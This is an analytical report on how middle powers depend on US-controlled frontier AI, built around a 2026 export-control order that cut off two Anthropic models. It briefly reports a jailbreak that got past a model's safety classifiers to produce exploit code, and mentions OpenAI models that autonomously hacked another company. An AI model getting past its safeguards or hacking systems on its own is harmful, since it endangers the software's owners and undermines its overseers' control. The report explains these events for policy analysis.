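# Middle powers' dependence on foreign frontier AI and their options for leverage with the United States

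## What do middle powers depend on, and who controls it?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is an advanced or large economy other than the United States and China that has some influence in AI but no frontier developer. The UK, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada are examples. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few American companies make them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hospitals, banks and ministries in the middle powers use these models without holding copies of them. They send requests to a data centre where the developer or a cloud company runs the model. The supplier, or a government with authority over it, can therefore end the service. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites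 this case as proof that the risk is real.

The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run without the developer's continued consent. Chinese developers offer near-frontier open-weight models at very low cost. But running a downloaded model still requires compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and middle powers own little of it. Compute for training is even more concentrated. In a chart Dror Poleg updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

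Analysts disagree about which countries are middle powers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as "middle AI powers". Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's possible decline over the next five years, proposes a coalition of the Netherlands, Germany and France, joined by countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but not India or the Gulf states. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht identifies middle powers by two features: an advanced economy to lose and assets with which to defend it. Poorer countries often have neither.

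Countries' strengths in AI are hard to compare because they differ in kind. The Gulf states have money and energy, India has a vast market, and the Netherlands has one company that every advanced chip factory needs. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) places the largest AI firms in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not in the UK, Germany or Japan. The EU is also hard to treat as a single power, because it negotiates trade as a bloc while its member states issue export licences and run their own security policy.

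### The layers beneath one request

Doctors at a German hospital might use an application to draft discharge letters. The application sends a doctor's notes to an AI model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The servers contain specialised chips, which a factory made using some of the most complex machines in the world.

| Layer | Typical suppliers | Governments that can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
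| Application | Often a European software firm | Germany and the EU |
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, over the company; the host country, over the building |
| Chips | Nvidia as designer, TSMC of Taiwan as manufacturer | United States, through export licences; Taiwan, over the factories |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML of the Netherlands, with Japanese and American firms | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States, each over its own firms; the United States also over some foreign-made tools |

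The middle layers overlap more than the table shows. *AI Chip Owners*, a data project from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use and rent most of their capacity from American cloud companies. The large clouds also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A hospital that changes its model supplier may therefore stay with the same cloud, and one that changes its cloud may still rely on Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up most of the world's AI compute. American "hyperscalers", the few companies with the largest data centres, also control most of the European cloud market, a concern raised in an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum and reported in Digital Watch's *Europe’s AI future increasingly depends on electricity and power infrastructure*.

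A data centre in Frankfurt can remain subject to US jurisdiction if an American company runs it. Amazon sells a "sovereign cloud" in Germany for 15% more than its standard service, according to a September 2026 essay by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The service operates in Europe, but Amazon is a US company, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel US providers to hand over data they store abroad. Japan is similarly exposed through its use of American chips. Its Noetra project will train Japanese models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that this leaves the project under US jurisdiction at the compute layer, even though the data, engineers and models are Japanese.

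"Foreign direct product rules" let the US Commerce Department claim control over an item made abroad, even if it never enters the United States, when its maker used certain American technology. The rules cover some semiconductor equipment, so a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker may have to comply with US controls as well as those of its own government.

A cutoff would do harm much faster at some layers than at others. An order against a model can disrupt the hospital within hours. If Washington refused new chip licences, the chips already in German data centres would keep working, and the harm would build up as demand grew and hardware aged. A halt in the supply of chipmaking tools would take even longer to do harm, because existing factories would keep producing with the machines they have. Europe and Japan are strong in the layers where a cutoff acts slowly, while the United States controls the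 layer where it acts fastest.

Companies have some of this power too. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, without an order from Washington.

Five layers are a simplification. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and records which elements each country's firms supply and which have production or operations on its territory. Swiss-headquartered firms supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnam's firms supply one, while four have production or operations in Vietnam. Neither kind of link proves that the government controls anything. To control an element, a government needs a law that lets it intervene, and it needs to know what it has. The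 record on such knowledge is poor, since a third of the elements are not mentioned in any of the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov examined.

### Shares of world compute

The most quoted measure of the imbalance comes from Europe 2031, which states that Europe controls five per cent of the world's AI compute and America eighty. The European figure holds up fairly well. The American one is at the high end, and the word "controls" doesn't distinguish between where chips are located and who owns them.

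Several other estimates put the American share at about 75%. Segal gives that figure for May 2025, with 15% for China. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, credits Epoch AI for its figures of 5% for the EU and nearly 75% for the United States. Draghi's essay gives under 5% for the EU and 75% for the United States, according to Feng's *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These figures probably come from one dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced that dataset, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but considered the distribution broadly representative. China's share is especially hard to measure, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat their Chinese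 figures as a lower bound.

Epoch AI now traces chips through customs records and adds domestic production, which avoids the need to find each data centre. By that count, which its *Geopolitics of AI* dates to October 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in the rest of the world.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
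|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal | Performance of chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not given |
| CFG | Capacity by location | nearly 75% | not given | 5% (EU only) |
| Europe 2031 | Compute "controlled", mid-2026 | 80% | about 11% | 5% |
| Epoch AI | Chips by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | within the remaining 18% |
| Epoch AI | Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five firms alone | not given | not given |

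The unit of measurement explains some of the spread. One can measure compute in gigawatts, the electrical power the hardware draws, or in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China's share is about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Other countries' shares are therefore higher in H100-equivalents, and an American share of 75% in gigawatts would be about 80% for the same hardware. Smuggling adds further uncertainty because Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which by its own median estimate make up roughly a third of China's total.

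The customs records suggest that countries outside the United States, China and Europe have more compute than forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, assumed for 2026 that the United States had 87% of compute, China 11% and all other countries together about 2%. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 rejected that last figure as too low and put Europe alone at 5%. Its published shares still leave only about 4% for the Gulf, India, Japan, South Korea and everyone else, while the customs records imply around 13% if Europe has 5%. The correction changes little for Europe, but it makes the remaining countries, taken together, considerably less marginal than the slogan of five against eighty implies.

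American companies probably own a larger share of the world's AI compute than is located in the United States, because they also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure excludes other American firms, such as Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed the developer xAI. It is quite plausible that American companies own 80% of the total, but the share located in the United States is lower than that.

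European firms and governments, by contrast, control less than the 5% that Europe hosts, perhaps much less. Most of the data centres now under construction there serve American technology companies, Draghi writes, and even Nscale, a specialist AI cloud that operates in Europe, sells most of its capacity to American buyers.

Europe 2031 forecasts that the US share of world capacity will fall to just under 70% by 2031 as China and the rest of the world build, while Europe's will climb to 8% in 2028 and then drop back to just above 5%. European capacity would still grow tenfold, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21, out of a world total near 370. Europe's starting share may be overstated. The forecast puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, growing roughly 2.2 times a year, so 2 gigawatts at the year's end would be closer to 3% than to 5%.

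### How dependence becomes power

Unequal shares alone do not give anyone power. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how trade creates power. It separates two benefits that a state draws from trade. The "supply effect" is the strength a state gains from imports, such as raw materials for war. The "influence effect" is the leverage it gains from being able to stop trading. A partner that would suffer from an interruption will make concessions to avoid one, so the stronger state may never need to carry out or even voice the threat.

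In Hirschman's analysis, the size of the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade ended, and how strong its domestic lobby for the relationship has become. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Germany also paid above world prices for the region's crops, which gave farmers and exporters there a stake in good relations with Berlin.

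Hirschman's account applies readily to AI. A hospital benefits from a foreign model and would need time to test a replacement and retrain its staff. Firms that have rebuilt their work around an American supplier come to urge their government not to quarrel with Washington. The account also shows that a dependent country can improve its position by shortening the time it needs to switch, spreading its purchases among more suppliers, or becoming more important to the supplier's country.

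Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (*International Security*, 2019). Global networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, gains two powers. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", and it can cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

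SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, shows how influence over a network can give a state the power to monitor others and the power to cut them off. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance, while the network kept working normally for its users. In 2012, under American pressure and an EU regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran lost much of its ability to trade. The two powers do not always come together. American agencies drew heavily on the data of US internet companies, but Washington made little use of the internet to shut other countries out.

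Whether an AI supplier can monitor its customers, cut them off, or both depends on which layer of the AI stack it supplies. A company that runs a model for a foreign ministry can in principle see the ministry's questions and close its account, so a government with power over the company may gain both abilities. Chips give their seller far less power once delivered, since Washington can block future shipments but learns little about what the delivered chips compute. An open-weight model on a ministry's own servers gives its developer neither ability. Measures against one danger may also do nothing about the other. Encryption and local data storage protect against monitoring, but a hospital whose records are secure from American surveillance can still lose its model overnight. Draghi was referring to a cutoff when he compared the loss of AI, for an economy that runs on it, to exclusion from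 the American financial system.

Leverage here means the ability to change another party's choice by making one option better or worse for it, at a loss one is willing to accept. That last condition rules out many threats. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it has if no deal is made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model is worth 10 a year to a country after it has paid the bill, and that the best open-weight substitute is worth 7. The country would lose 3 without access, so it will concede up to that much to keep it. If the supplier earns a profit of 1 from the country's business, neither side would take the country's threat to walk away seriously, because the country would lose three times as much as the supplier.

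A substitute worth 9 would cut the country's loss to 1. The country would then be much harder to coerce, but it would have no new leverage, since the supplier still stands to lose only 1. To gain leverage, the country needs something the other side would miss if it were withheld, such as tools for its chip factories, or something the other side wants and does not yet have. Much of the argument over "AI sovereignty" confuses reducing dependence with gaining leverage. Europe 2031 argues firmly for gaining leverage, which it says comes from being indispensable rather than "half-heartedly self-sufficient".

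### Access and influence

A middle power might want leverage for two different purposes. One is frontier access, meaning that its firms and government can use the best models on stated terms and in sufficient volume. The other is a say in how fast the United States develops AI, under what safety rules, and with whom in charge. Europe 2031 mentions both when it expresses hope that a coalition could "secure access to frontier AI or … demand safer, more reliable models". Leicht draws a similar distinction, describing countries on the periphery of the AI economy that would neither benefit nor get a say.

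Access to frontier AI is a smaller request than influence over its development. In normal times the companies want to sell, so a middle power has to keep Washington from blocking sales and keep its own place in the queue when capacity runs short. The United States can grant access to one ally and refuse it to another, and both sides can write the terms into a contract. Influence over development requires the American government or its companies to change what they are doing, perhaps by slowing down in a race with China. Any gain in safety would benefit every country, including those that had not pressed for it, so each middle power has a reason to leave the pressing to others. Commitments about development are also harder to verify because the work happens inside private laboratories.

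The aims can conflict. Europe's most tested form of influence is regulation, and Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Draghi warns that a future US administration could make access to frontier models conditional on changes to Europe's digital rules or taxes. Feng quotes the warning but names no case where this has happened. If it did happen, Europe would have to give up some of its influence to keep access.

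## What happened when Washington restricted access in 2026?

Anthropic limited access to its strongest model before Washington did. On 7 April 2026 it gave a preview of Claude Mythos to a group of technology and cybersecurity firms and withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many of these flaws as possible before attackers had similar tools.

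Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud business among the launch partners. US government agencies and more than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received the model. The notable foreign recipient was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described the rest of the world as excluded, and reported worries that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

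On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and that each had to meet its security requirements. At about the same time, it offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation.

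On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer such models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause in the order that ruled out any new "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

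The official reason for the restrictions was a pair of models that Anthropic released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

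The White House learned of this, and about a day of tense calls with Anthropic followed. At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to stop all foreigners from using either model. Within hours it switched both off for everyone. The Europe 2031 scenario had appeared the day before the order.

### How the order worked

An export control is a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or services to foreign persons. The US Commerce Department usually imposes one by publishing a rule listing the items it covers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter that requires a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes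 that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company supplied the models to foreigners without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

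The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco is treated like one in Toronto, unless the engineer has become a US permanent resident or citizen. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that it could have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

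The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests come from other companies' software, which passes on questions from their staff and customers, rather than from a person who has logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that these companies would also have to control which of their users could reach the model.

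Officials may have wanted the global shutdown. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays reports that they meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the risk, and were not targeting Britain or Europe. If so, Commerce restricted foreign access because that was the part of Anthropic's business it had the legal power to restrict. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

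### Legal doubts

Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers but not the model's parameters, or "weights". In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

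Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology through "distillation", in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules already exclude "object code", the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests instead treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That fits the regulations better, but Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole.

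The military-intelligence regulation was also an odd basis for such a broad ban, since it concerns a short list of countries. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using it to control access by every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told another House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

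On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The suit was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A court might not have stopped the order, since Rozenshtein had called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Even a good legal case would have done little to help a foreign hospital or bank in the meantime, because Anthropic had to comply the evening the order came.

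### A jailbreak, or pressure on Anthropic?

The administration described the order as a reluctant response to a security threat. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

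Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government published no technical evidence at the time. Kessler testified in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

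The Trump administration and Anthropic were already in conflict before the June order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

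The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later complicates this explanation. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". OpenAI had no part in the Pentagon quarrel, so officials were evidently worried about cyber abilities in other companies' models too, not only those of a company they disliked. Still, the government only made a request of OpenAI before its launch, whereas it had issued Anthropic an order with penalties after the company had already launched.

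The jailbreak report probably explains why officials acted that week, and their bad relationship with Anthropic may explain why talks gave way to an order within about a day. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Middle powers such as Britain, France and Canada had done nothing to cause the cutoff and could not have prevented it by changing their own policies.

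### How allied governments reacted

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The allies' public complaints were mostly measured. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he also warned that American AI firms could lose value if access to their products was turned on and off like a light switch, and promised more money for France's own AI industry.

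Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. A European Commission spokesman said that measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to TechRound. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the episode to argue for more "sovereign AI capability". Bruno Retailleau, an opposition politician and French presidential candidate, said more bluntly that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". But Tom's Hardware observed that many of the politicians who called the ban a wake-up call did not name the United States.

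US allies privately asked for exemptions. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that G7 leaders had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. One said that several delegations had raised wider access with American officials, mainly with Lutnick around the summit's opening dinner. Another said that the partners could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). The National (2026) reported that European leaders expected to avoid Trump's feud with Anthropic and lobby for trusted status. Downing Street asked for a British exemption, but the Telegraph reported that it had "zero chance" of getting one. Officials indicated that any relaxation of the restrictions would probably apply globally. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report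 that the administration would exempt no G7 ally.

The summit ended with a joint promise to coordinate more closely on advanced AI, while the trusted-partners idea remained under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The EU held its own talks with the White House. It had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than with the company that made it, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

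These accounts describe requests, warnings and plans to spend more at home, but no threats to withhold chipmaking tools, market access or anything else Washington needs. Macron's remark about the value of American firms came closest, but it was a prediction about customers and investors.

### Why the controls ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more partners, including some abroad.

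Lutnick attached three conditions, according to a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

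Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it reported blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing cooperation, but together they gave Washington more insight into future releases than it had in May.

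Lutnick's stated reasons all concerned Anthropic. His 26 June letter credited talks with the company for "significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After the restrictions were lifted, he wrote on X that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives his statement, which does not mention allies. The order of events also fits this, as the first relief came eleven days after the allies raised the matter at Evian and went only to American organisations.

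The administration had other reasons to settle. The order kept foreign researchers at Anthropic away from the models they were developing, which is why AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* had predicted that access would return early. Members of Congress were demanding explanations, a customer had sued, and a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

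There is no direct evidence that the allies' reaction ended the controls, and they got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else. There is good evidence that Anthropic's concessions were a large part of the reason. The best argument for some allied influence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit, which Macron hosted, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. The allies may also have made their case more forcefully in private than anyone has reported.

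### Access since July

By December 2026, both the US government and AI companies had placed limits on access to new models, and it was sometimes hard to tell which of them had decided on a particular limit.

| Date in 2026 | Limit | Who decided | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview only for selected partners | Anthropic | Few foreign users |
| 12 June | Licence needed for foreigners to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cutoff to Americans | Neither model available |
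| 26 June | GPT-5.6 first for a small trusted group | OpenAI, at the government's request | Wider release delayed |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 only for Glasswing partners | Anthropic; officials' role unclear | No pre-release test by the UK institute |
| 30 November | No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | The public waits, in the United States as elsewhere |

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Kessler's testimony to the House committee that month makes the denial less reassuring, because it described a voluntary process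 that companies were not entirely free to refuse. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process, which was set out in the executive order.

The detailed rules for that process were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models the process covered and whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A British or Japanese minister could not have looked up the terms on which their country's testers might see the next model.

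Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called this a first for a major model. Anthropic gave no reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so this may have been one company's decision about one model. UK officials feared that American labs were aligning themselves with a more protectionist Washington. That same month the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at last began testing Mythos 5, but it did not get the newer version.

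Some members of Congress want the government to have a more explicit power to stop a model. In July, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models autonomously hacked another company. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. The bill would give shutdowns a clearer legal basis than a letter based on export law, but a shutdown would still cut off foreign customers as completely as the one in June did.

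Anthropic imposed the most recent limit itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Unlike the June order, the pause does not single out foreigners. But if Anthropic gives new models to selected partners first, as it did with Mythos, foreign governments will have to compete to be among them. That would be an early case of the scarce access that Leicht forecasts, without any order from Washington.

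## How much does a country lose without the best models?

The harm from a cutoff depends on what a country can use instead. A 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, introduces the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). If a country values the best model at 10 a year and the best substitute at 7, the premium is 3.

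Usefulness is hard to measure directly, so researchers work out how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

### The gap in months and in points

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It uses an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

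This kind of lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Other major releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at launch, with no clear trend.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. In late 2025 it put the average lag at three months and 7 points. Its average for January through May 2026 was four months and 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

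The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In October 2026, Lee and Barry compared models on a cyber version of the ECI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's March and April models, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

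The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In July it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has roughly held since. The US government restricted Mythos 5 and other models in June, but by November anyone could download a model that did about as well on three of AISI's new ranges.

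Another approach measures the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on this measure. The length of task that closed models can handle doubled about every 5.5 months, so they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla estimates that the difference matters in practice for tasks of roughly eight to twelve hours, because both kinds of model can do shorter tasks and neither can do longer ones.

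| Source | What it compares | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open against best closed model | 93 days | 337 against 368 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months | 8 points |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | about 4.4 months | 1.74 times |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months | 160 against 171 |

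If progress speeds up, open models could fall further behind closed models in what they can do while staying the same number of months behind. For example, if the length of task that closed models can handle doubled every three months, a 4.4-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks almost 2.8 times as long as open models could.

### What benchmarks miss

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions they can see. The comparison may be out of date, but developers are still tempted to do this.

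Closed models also do better in tests on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed ones did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis. The open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart.

Mozilla, which supports open models, finds that the gap between open and closed models varies by task. The open model Kimi K3 roughly matched the best closed models at building websites. On professional knowledge work, the closed model Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. That is a real advantage, but the open model is still useful for such work.

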